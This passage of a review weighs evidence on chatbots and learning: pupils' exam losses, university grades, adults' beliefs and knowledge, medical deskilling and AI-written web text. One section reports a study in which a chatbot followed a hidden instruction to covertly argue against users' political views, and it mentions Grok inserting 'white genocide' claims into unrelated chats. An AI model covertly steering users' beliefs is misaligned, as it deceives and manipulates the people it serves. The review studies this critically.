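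That contrast is probably too stark, because the fall of 1.4 standard deviations is in pupils' average scores across subjects. Pupils differ less in their averages than in any one subject, so the same percentage fall equals more standard deviations. In maths alone, scores fell by 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations, which is still a very large loss and would move an average pupil to about the 20th percentile.

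Strömberg and colleagues note that the Turkish trial of a plain chatbot found a similar loss of 17%. But the Turkish students took an exam on material they had just practised with the chatbot, whereas the Chinese pupils also spent about 35 hours a week in class. The time they saved on homework was only 5% or 6% of their weekly study time. For exam scores to fall by 20%, homework must therefore be much more valuable than other study, or AI must have affected other schoolwork too. Strömberg and colleagues think both are likely. They cite research showing that people learn more from practice questions than from the same time spent on ordinary study, and that practice questions help them learn new material afterwards.

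### Could something other than AI explain the fall?

*Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026) relies on pupils' own reports of AI use, which it lists as a limitation. If pupils had reported starting later than they actually did, their scores should have begun to fall before the reported date, and they didn't. If they had reported starting too early, the loss would appear to build up more slowly but eventually reach the same size. A pupil who hid her use would count as a non-user, which would make the estimated loss too small.

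Faulty memory could cause a more serious error. A pupil whose marks fell in spring 2024 might wrongly recall a year later that she had started using AI around then. Her marks would then seem to have fallen when she started using AI, even if AI had not caused the fall. Pupils could avoid this error by looking up their registration date, but the researchers couldn't check whether they had done so.

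Pupils might also start using AI because something has gone wrong in their lives. The World Bank gives the example of children whose parents move away for work, who often do much worse at school afterwards. Strömberg and colleagues reply that scores almost never fall that much among pupils who aren't using AI. They count only five non-users whose average score dropped by more than 20% in six months. The note to one of their charts gives a different count, with only four drops of 12% or more in 212,370 monthly observations.

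On either count, ordinary misfortunes are unlikely to explain the result. But it is odd that so few teenagers in such a large group had a bad half-year. Drops of 20% in a single subject occur in about 4% of observations, and averaging across subjects smooths out much of this variation, but illness and family trouble should presumably still have lowered more pupils' averages. It is also odd that about three-quarters of the families have a recorded monthly income below 1,000 yuan (around $140), when the county's annual output per person is nearly $6,000. These oddities are good reasons for an independent team to check the underlying records, though they don't show that the main result is wrong.

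The average loss of 27% in the social sciences is also puzzling. Only 30% to 40% of pupils said they used AI for subjects other than maths and English, so at most half of adopters used it for politics or geography. If AI harmed only those pupils, their scores would have to have fallen by at least 54% to produce that average. Pupils may have used AI more widely than they admitted, or it may have reduced their effort in every subject. A general loss of interest in school, with AI use as one symptom, would also fit this pattern.

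Changes in exams or marking are easier to rule out. Henkel points out that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams, and teachers write and mark the monthly ones. But scores also fell by about 23% on county-wide exams, in which pupils at different schools answer the same questions. Outside experts write the entrance exams, and two people mark each answer without knowing whose it is. Lack of effort on the day is also an unlikely explanation, because these exams determine pupils' next school or college.

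Strömberg and colleagues also tested whether AI users affected their classmates. Non-users' scores did not fall significantly as more of the class took up AI, which is evidence against large spillovers within classes. This result doesn't rule out an effect that reached every class in the county at once.

The study provides strong evidence that pupils who started using AI fell behind, and homework outsourcing is the most plausible reason. The exact size of the loss is much less certain, because the study covers one fairly poor county with 50 to 60 pupils in a class and is still a working paper. The loss may also be shrinking. Measured five months after adoption, it fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. It also shrank among a fixed group who had started in October 2022, so a changing mix of users does not fully explain the decline. Pupils or teachers may have been adapting.

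### The gap between homework and exams

Teachers can't see what pupils do with chatbots at home, but they can compare homework with supervised exams. In the Chinese county, higher homework scores went with higher exam scores among pupils who didn't use AI, but with lower exam scores among AI users whose homework scores were above average.

The gap between homework and exam scores can grow because homework scores rise or because exam scores fall, and only the fall in exam scores is evidence of lost learning. In the Chinese county, the gap grew by 38 percentage points, 18 from higher homework scores and 20 from lower exam scores. To use the gap as a warning sign, schools would need exams of constant difficulty and several years of scores from before chatbots.

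Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, compared homework with exams in six spring terms of a C programming course at Purdue University in the United States. The same instructor taught the course each time, with similar assignments and exams. Whenever students test their programs, the course server saves a copy. The team's software searches these copies for signs of AI use, such as C features that the course doesn't teach, or at least 30 new lines added at 15 or more a minute. It combines the signs into a score for each student.

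| Spring term | Average AI score on homework | Correlation between AI score and exam results |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | +0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | Near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | Near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

A correlation of −0.54 means that differences in AI scores statistically account for about 29% of the variation in exam results. In 2026, staff reviewed the most suspicious cases by hand and flagged 267 of 584 students, or 45.7%. The flagged students averaged 61.9% on the exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%.

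These results don't show how much of the difference AI caused, since students who find programming hard have more reason to use AI. The near-zero correlations in early years are unsurprising, because almost nobody had a high AI score then. The detector may also exaggerate the trend, because the team chose its signs of AI use by looking at code from recent models, and the detector may therefore have missed code from the chatbots of 2023.

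False alarms are possible too. A student who already knows C may use features the course hasn't taught, and one who writes code in another program may paste it in large blocks. But experienced programmers presumably do well in exams, so such false alarms would tend to hide the negative correlation rather than create it. Among the 150 students with the highest scores, reviewers found the evidence too weak to proceed in only four cases.

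### What the Brown exam scores can prove

In one Brown University course, the average exam score fell from about 96% on the take-home midterm to 49% on the supervised final. The professor, Roberto Serrano, concluded that at least 50 of his 86 students had used AI on the midterm. Many papers contained the same convoluted proof, which ChatGPT also produced when he gave it his questions. Other people suggested that the final was harder or that students were more anxious when they took it, which shows how hard such a gap is to interpret.

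Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, analysed the published scores of the 59 students who took both exams. (This is Chad Topaz, not Maxim Topaz of the Lancet audit.) A harder final or widespread anxiety should lower most scores by similar amounts and leave the students' ranking mostly unchanged. Topaz and Bahl estimated that the correlation between the two exams would then be about 0.4 to 0.7. The actual correlation was 0.06, and individual changes ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 100.

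To test for a weak link between midterm and final scores, the researchers shuffled the final scores among the students 100,000 times. In about 65% of the shuffles, the correlation was at least as far from zero as the real one (p = 0.65), so they found no detectable link. Many midterm scores were at or near the maximum, but simulations that allowed for this showed that the test would usually have detected a link as strong as the innocent explanations predict.

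The link between midterm and final scores could have broken down because students submitted answers that weren't their own work, or because the final tested very different knowledge and skills. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right or who cheated. The class was also unusual because enrolment had risen from a typical 30 to 86 after Serrano announced a take-home exam. After he announced that the final would be supervised, 27 students dropped out or skipped it, and about 22 of them had perfect midterm scores.

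The episode is therefore good evidence that a take-home exam can stop measuring what students know, though it is weak evidence that they know less. The 49% average was lower than on any of Serrano's earlier finals, but nobody knows how this unusual class would have done without chatbots.

### University grades have changed less

If students everywhere were handing in chatbots' work, their grades should have risen most in courses that rely on unsupervised assignments. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* tested this with data on about 1.2 million enrolments in 1,391 courses at an American university between 2016 and 2025. The researchers used 2019 syllabuses to calculate what share of each course's final grade came from unsupervised work, such as essays and take-home exams. They then compared changes in grades between courses where that share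 was higher and courses where it was lower.

The pandemic makes the result hard to interpret because it disrupted these courses just before ChatGPT's release. Grades run from 0 to 4. Compared with the years before the pandemic, the difference in grades between fully unsupervised and fully supervised courses was 0.010 points higher after ChatGPT's release. During the pandemic it had been 0.060 points lower. If a share λ (lambda) of the pandemic's effect persisted, the estimated effect of AI is roughly

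0.010 + 0.060λ.

The effect therefore lies between 0.01 and 0.07 grade points. Even allowing for sampling error, the researchers could rule out an effect above 0.11 points, which is less than half the difference between a B− and a B.

Two other studies found clearer increases in grades. At an Israeli university, Hausman and colleagues estimated that grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses based mostly on take-home work, though the effect was not significant in their strictest comparisons. At a Texas university, Chirikov found that the share of A grades rose by about 13 percentage points in courses with the most writing and coding. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that this increase came mainly from unsupervised homework, with no comparable gain in supervised exams. Most of the three studies' estimates are statistically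 compatible when put on the same scale.

Students may be learning less even if their grades have barely changed. Lecturers can mark more strictly when assignments improve, and some give a fixed share of students an A however good the work is. The comparison would also miss a loss of skill that lowered grades equally in both kinds of course. So the result doesn't contradict the Chinese study, which used closed-book exams and compared pupils instead of courses.

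Another test in the same study comes closer to measuring whether grades still reflect ability. Before the pandemic, a student who had scored 100 points higher than classmates on the SAT typically got a course grade about 0.21 points higher. If chatbots let weaker students hand in work as good as everyone else's, this link should have weakened most in unsupervised courses, but the researchers found no such difference. They could rule out a weakening of more than about a sixth. The university had stopped requiring test scores for students who entered in 2021 or later, but the result was similar among those who had entered earlier.

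The syllabuses show no widespread return to supervised exams. For the typical student, unsupervised work made up between 50% and 63% of the final grade after ChatGPT's release, compared with half or less before the pandemic. Some universities have changed faster. Topaz and Bahl report that the number of take-home finals at Princeton fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026. Such changes may improve learning, but they make grades harder to compare from year to year.

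### What national and international tests can add

PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds run by the OECD, avoids many of these problems because pupils take it under supervision and their own teachers don't mark it. The 2022 round took place before ChatGPT's release and the 2025 round after it, so comparing the two covers the years when chatbots spread.

If chatbots lowered scores across a whole country as much as they did in the Chinese county, a national test should detect it, unless something else raised scores at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by 9.9% by June 2025, counting users and non-users together. If maths fell by the same percentage, that would be nearly 0.4 standard deviations, or almost 40 points on PISA's scale. The average maths score in OECD countries fell by about 15 points between 2018 and 2022.

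Smaller effects are much harder to separate from the pandemic and from trends that began before it. In the United States, the average eighth-grade reading score on NAEP, the main national assessment, fell by about three points between 2017 and 2019, before both the pandemic and ChatGPT. It fell by another two points between 2022 and 2024.

Asking pupils about their AI use when they take the test would help show who uses it, but not what effect it had. PISA tests different pupils in each round, so it can't show how someone's score changed after they started using a chatbot. Among pupils in the Chinese county who adopted AI, those who had been in the top third before it arrived started using it two to three months earlier, on average, than those in the bottom third. A single survey early in the spread of AI use could therefore have shown users doing better at schoolwork than non-users, even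 if AI had been lowering the users' scores. If pupils and parents agreed, education authorities could learn more from national tests by linking each pupil's results over several years to dated records of AI use.

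## Do adults' knowledge and judgement change over weeks and months of use?

Most adults never sit another exam after they finish their education, so there is no equivalent of school records to show whether they know less than they used to. Researchers have to test them directly, and the result depends on whether the test measures beliefs, depth of knowledge or unaided judgement, because each can change without the others. Someone who asks a chatbot about measles vaccines may come away correctly believing that they are safe, but still be unable to explain why and be no better at judging the next health story he sees.

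### Beliefs after asking a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied beliefs about political issues in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first surveyed 2,499 adults just after the July 2024 general election. They estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up information relevant to their vote, although only 9% of respondents named chatbots as a source of political information.

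They then ran a trial in which 1,147 people researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after, participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics. On the topics they researched, belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

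The trial makes it unlikely that chatbots are much less effective than search, but they could be modestly less effective. Research widened the gap between participants' agreement with true statements and with false ones by 0.26 on the study's scale. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% range from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues treat this as no difference because the range covers every effect they had declared negligible in advance. Equivalence tests normally require the range to fit inside the negligible zone.

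Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* also found, in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, that people learned about as much with ChatGPT as with Google and understood the material somewhat better. The chatbots in the British trial mostly couldn't search the web, so current ones may do better. But participants answered the final questions soon after their research, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* leaves long-term effects to future work.

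### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Daily use of a chatbot might change people's beliefs more than a single session does, especially if the developer wants to change them. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a much subtler version of this.

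The researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. During the eight weeks, participants earned money for having at least ten conversations a week.

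Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate could easily be due to chance, since its 95% range runs from -1.6 to 3.7 points.

The covert version had few chances to persuade people. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news to the home page and made other changes after five weeks to create more openings. People whose usual subjects gave the chatbot more openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. A typical covert conversation had only 54 words about basic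 income, a quarter as many as a typical open one. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Timing probably explains part of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many covert mentions came weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open conversation's 0.36. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this comparison as causal.

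People who fear slow drift assume that small influences add up. If covert persuasion added 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks, attitudes would move by about 0.22 in a year, which would matter in most elections. The weekly surveys showed no such build-up, but each weekly estimate had a standard error of nearly 0.02, too large to distinguish a steady climb to 0.034 from no change at all. The trial is good evidence that a hidden instruction on one subject doesn't change many minds within two months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no sign in ordinary use of the strong effects researchers get in studies.

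Single conversations can have effects that last for weeks. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to half of them. The effect of this instruction fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 over three weeks. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. This isn't necessarily harmful, because some of them may have been overconfident.

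### Errors that don't favour one side

A study that measures how far people move towards one side of an argument, as Velez and colleagues' did, could miss the effects of ordinary chatbot errors. Suppose a chatbot tells half its users that unemployment is two points higher than it is, and tells the other half that it is two points lower. If they all believe it, every user is wrong even though their average belief is correct. To detect scattered errors like these, researchers would have to ask questions with known answers and count how many people get them wrong.

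Errors also reach people more easily than covert arguments do. A hidden instruction about basic income takes effect only in a suitable conversation, but a factual error can appear in the answer to any question, when the user is presumably paying attention and may have no other source. In *The Chat-Chamber Effect* (Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos, 2025), participants used ChatGPT or Google to find out how many openly LGBTQIA+ politicians held elected office in India and Ireland. Some of ChatGPT's answers were wrong but fitted what the users already believed, and the users didn't check them. The study used ChatGPT 3.5, which made far more mistakes than current chatbots, so it shows how users come to accept errors but not how often they do so today.

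The British trial is reassuring because it did use statements with known answers, and people became more accurate overall. But it covered four well-documented political issues, so it can't show what happens when someone asks about hundreds of less familiar things over a year.

### Summaries compared with web links

People can recognise a true statement without knowing much about the subject, so Melumad and Yun (2025) measured depth of knowledge in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for an imaginary friend. Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time on their research, felt they had learned less, and wrote shorter, more generic advice with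 fewer facts. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people who rated such advice without knowing how it had been researched found the chatbot-based advice less helpful and were less willing to follow it.

Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary, to test whether Google users had simply seen more facts. The summary still led to thinner advice. Another experiment found a similar result when it compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overview. Adding web links to a chatbot's answers didn't solve the problem. Melumad (2025) explains in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that people who already had a summary weren't motivated to explore the sources.

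In the experiments, people who had learned from web links also wrote more varied advice than people who had read AI summaries (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). Friends who get their advice from summary readers would therefore hear a narrower range of explanations.

However, the length and originality of someone's advice depend on effort as well as knowledge. Participants who had used a chatbot felt less ownership of their advice and put less thought into it, so some may have known more than they wrote. They also had little reason to try hard, because their pay didn't depend on the advice's quality. A factual test a few weeks later, taken without the chatbot, would show more clearly what they had learned. At Middlebury College, students who chose to use AI for explanations did better than the control group on such a test a week later.

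The results on beliefs and depth of knowledge are compatible. A good summary may be enough for someone to reject a false claim about crime rates, but reading and comparing several sources may better prepare them to explain the subject later. Melumad recommends chatbots for quick factual answers but advises against relying on their summaries alone for deeper knowledge.

### Judging new claims without help

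The ability to correct errors depends on people noticing false claims that no chatbot has checked for them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, MIT Media Lab, 2025) tested this with 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants first judged alone whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

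The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when participants judged new items immediately afterwards, they did 15.3% worse in week four than in the first session, mainly because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, didn't change significantly.

The scores from the start of each session are the better measure of lasting skill, because participants had gone two weeks without the study's chatbot. Those scores showed no clear gain or loss. Scores may have dropped after the discussions because people try less hard when a chatbot has just done the same work for them. Participants may also have been bored by the third session, or the last set of items may have been harder. The study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so it can't separate these explanations.

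The study was also too small to detect a modest change. If all 67 people judged four items, each score is based on 268 judgements, and the difference between two sessions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A true gain or loss of seven points could therefore look like no change.

The chatbot in this study was unusually reliable because the researchers removed the six items, out of 55, that it misjudged. Any loss of skill would therefore have come from relying on correct answers. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, people did better alone after the chatbot asked questions and guided their reasoning, and worse after it gave the answer immediately. The researchers didn't randomise these styles, so the conversations may have differed in other ways.

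### Doctors after using detection software

Hospitals record the results of thousands of similar procedures, which makes it easier to look for skill loss among professionals. The best-known evidence concerns software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines a patient's bowel with a camera. The software recognises images and is not a chatbot, but it raises the same question of whether people get worse at a task after a tool has helped them with it.

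*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their centres introduced AI software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal pattern could explain some of the fall. For example, if doctors tended to use the software on patients at higher risk, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer growths to find.

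A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used similar software. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
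|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, though, the 95% range includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software also hadn't helped those doctors find more polyps, which may mean they never relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and the usual improvement from practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

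Together, the two studies make deskilling plausible but unproven, and they are only indirect evidence about chatbots. A doctor who uses detection software gets help with one narrow task many times a week, whereas most people ask chatbots about many different things and may not rely on them for any one skill often enough to lose it.

### Following the same adults for years

No study yet appears to have tested the same adults' unaided knowledge every year as their chatbot use changed. *The calculator analogy* also notes the lack of longitudinal studies of long-term effects. Some panels follow the same people's web browsing. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Lam found that people's browsing changed little at first, but from about 20 weeks after adopting a chatbot, they searched less and visited fewer small websites. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*,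 instead found signs that people who used language models explored the web more widely. Browsing records don't show whether either group knew more or less as a result. But the delay in Lam's data suggests that an eight-week trial may end before people's habits change.

To detect a small yearly loss, researchers would have to give the same adults a supervised, unaided test every year. The adults could answer factual questions on subjects people ask chatbots about, explain a subject from memory, and judge several dozen unfamiliar claims. The questions would have to be equally difficult each year but new, so that people couldn't remember the answers.

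The persuasion trial is a useful guide to sample size. Its main comparison included 2,566 people and had a standard error of 0.018, small enough to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations about four times in five. The standard error would have been about 0.04 if participants had not answered the same questions before the experiment. A yearly knowledge test could be as precise only if one year's scores predicted the next year's as well as the trial's earlier answers predicted its later ones, and if the groups differed clearly in chatbot use.

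Running a study for longer helps more than adding participants. If a loss of 0.05 standard deviations a year accumulated for three years, it would reach 0.15, and researchers could detect it with about a ninth as many people as a one-year study would need. But it is difficult to keep participants that long. The persuasion trial lost almost a fifth of its participants in eight weeks, and a panel that lost a fifth every year would have only about half left after three years. If heavy chatbot users were more likely to leave, the remaining participants' scores would make the loss look smaller than it was.

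Surveys asking people how much they rely on chatbots wouldn't measure what they can still do, though they would be much cheaper to run. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, argue that people probably don't notice gradual changes in their own beliefs and standards of evidence. Self-reports can also mislead over short periods. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but scored lower on a test than those who used traditional methods. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), which tested a voting-advice chatbot, the odds of reporting a larger gain in political knowledge were 2.4 times as high for people who used chatbots daily as for people who rarely or never did. The daily users may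 have learned more, or may just have liked chatbots more.

Even if people accurately reported how much they rely on chatbots, that wouldn't be evidence that they had lost skills. A nurse who always asks a chatbot to convert units may still do it well by hand, and another who seldom asks may have forgotten how.

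## What can the web, Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites reveal?

Public archives hold what people published online before and after chatbots spread, so researchers can look for changes even though nobody has tested the same adults every year. They have used the archives to estimate how much text AI now writes, how often people still answer one another's questions in public, and how many readers still visit the sources behind an answer. These estimates measure activity, which can rise or fall without any change in what people know.

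### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

To estimate how much text AI writes, researchers run a large sample through a detector, a program that classifies text by its wording. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The correction for missed texts and false alarms is the same formula as for excess words in scientific abstracts, written in these terms:

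true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. If it flags 12% of texts, the estimated true share of AI text is 0.10/0.88, or about 11%. If it flags 3%, the estimate is only about 1%, because most of the flags are false alarms. Estimates of small shares also depend heavily on the assumed specificity. If specificity is 0.97 instead, the estimate falls to zero when 3% of texts are flagged, but only to about 10% when 12% are flagged.

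A detector may wrongly flag human text more often on real web pages than in standard tests. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a detector called Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in such tests. On web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A stronger commercial detector then checked 20,100 of the old pages and flagged only two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

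Old pages therefore give researchers a good way to measure specificity. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires text that is known to be AI-written and resembles what current models produce. When tested on non-English text written by models from around 2023, Open Pangram detected only 36% of it.

### How much online text AI writes

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an archive of roughly monthly web snapshots. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They also estimate about 2% for December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a little error probably remains.

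*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI in only 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and detector, but their figure for pages entirely in English is 33%. Correcting for detector errors explains little of this gap. With a sensitivity of 0.72, roughly what Open Pangram achieved on English text, and a false alarm rate of 1%, the 10% becomes 13%. Bestvater and colleagues seem to have used a stricter cut-off, which would lower sensitivity, but sensitivity would have to fall to about 0.28 to raise their estimate to 33%. Visokay and colleagues also excluded menus and pages with little text. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the share for English pages could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

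Estimates for new text are higher, because a snapshot of the web includes many pages older than ChatGPT. The methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of pages have a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also estimates 35%, for websites new in mid-2025. The marketing agency Graphite estimates nearly 50% for news articles, blog posts and listicles, and says the share has been flat for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

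AI text makes up a smaller share of news and Wikipedia. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers through a detector and found AI use in 9.1%. The detector flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain much of this. The main estimate for Wikipedia is two years old. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) flagged over 5% of new English articles, using a cut-off that flagged 1% of older ones.

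| Estimate | What it covers | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English web pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, blog posts and listicles | Early 2026 | Nearly 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | New American newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9% |
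| Brooks and colleagues | New English Wikipedia articles | 2024 | Over 5% |

The trends also seem to conflict. If AI consistently wrote half of new pages, its share of all pages would keep rising, but more slowly each year. Instead, Visokay and colleagues found that the share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and has grown by 8.1 a year since. AI may still be spreading on pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as small-business websites. About four-fifths of the increase came from the sites with the fewest important links to them, a group that includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service.

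A count of pages overstates how much AI text people read, because AI text is more common on less connected sites. By August 2026, the AI share was 27.5% in the least connected group of sites, 11.6% in the most connected, and about 6% on American government and university sites. Similarly, Russell and colleagues found AI use in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3% at smaller ones. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) reports a tenfold rise in fully AI-generated articles at local outlets. But nearly all the articles flagged from before ChatGPT were presumably false alarms, so the tenfold figure depends on the detectors' error rate as well as on AI use.

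### Is the AI-written text less accurate?

Text written by AI or other programs isn't necessarily wrong. Wikipedia's first bot created articles from American census results, and programs have generated more than half of the articles in the Vietnamese edition, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025). Researchers have to check facts as well as authorship to learn whether the information supply is getting worse, and few have done so.

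Dolezal and colleagues had a language model extract factual claims from web pages published between 2022 and 2025 and paid 50 people to check them against reliable sources. Months with more AI text did not have more false claims. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and could easily be due to chance.

This is the best direct evidence so far that AI text hasn't made the web less accurate, but the test was small. Each checker reviewed up to five claims from each of five pages, for a total of at most 1,250 checks, or about 38 a month. If 10% of claims are false, a monthly estimate from 38 checks has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the study could have missed a rise of several points. The checkers took 41 minutes on average, which may have been less than two minutes per claim. They were probably more likely to catch a wrong date than a missing qualification.

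Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that their detector had labelled as AI-generated and 100 labelled as human-written. They found invented or false claims in 41 of the first group and five of the second. If those rates hold for the whole sample, in which 5.2% of articles were fully AI-generated, AI would add about two faulty articles per hundred published.

That figure rests on the assumption that the same newspapers would otherwise have published articles as accurate as the human ones. AI-generated articles are more common at small papers, which may have fewer editors to catch anyone's mistakes. One paper in the sample, the *Argonaut*, appeared to consist entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. Comparing AI and human articles from the same newsroom would show AI's effect on accuracy more clearly. It is also unclear how thorough the accuracy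 check was. Russell and colleagues list wrong statistics and dates among the errors they found, but elsewhere say they checked only whether quotations were genuine.

The evidence on whether AI makes writing less varied is mixed. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written ones were, though both scores were close to zero (0.070 and 0.053, where identical texts score 1). *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) simulated a news market where AI rewrites existing articles. The rewrites were less similar to other journalists' articles than those articles were to one another. But when AI rewrote a news agency's text, it left out more than twice as many of the names as journalists did, which could make it harder for readers to trace where a claim came from.

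### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

People also add to public knowledge when they answer strangers' questions on open websites. On Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, each answer stays online for anyone who later has the same problem, whereas a chatbot's answer helps only the person who asked.

Posting on Stack Overflow fell soon after ChatGPT's release. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), the first version of a study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, compared the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was less likely to affect posting. Over six months, posting on Stack Overflow fell 15.6% relative to the other sites. The version published in 2024 puts the fall at 25%. Xue and colleagues compared different parts of Stack Overflow with one another and found an average fall of 14%, which grew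 to as much as 27.9% over time. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that the number of answers also fell, from 543,533 before ChatGPT to 425,391 after, a drop of 22%, but it had no comparison group.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but none in Reddit's communities for software developers. They suggest that people go to such communities partly for recognition and company, which a chatbot can't easily replace.

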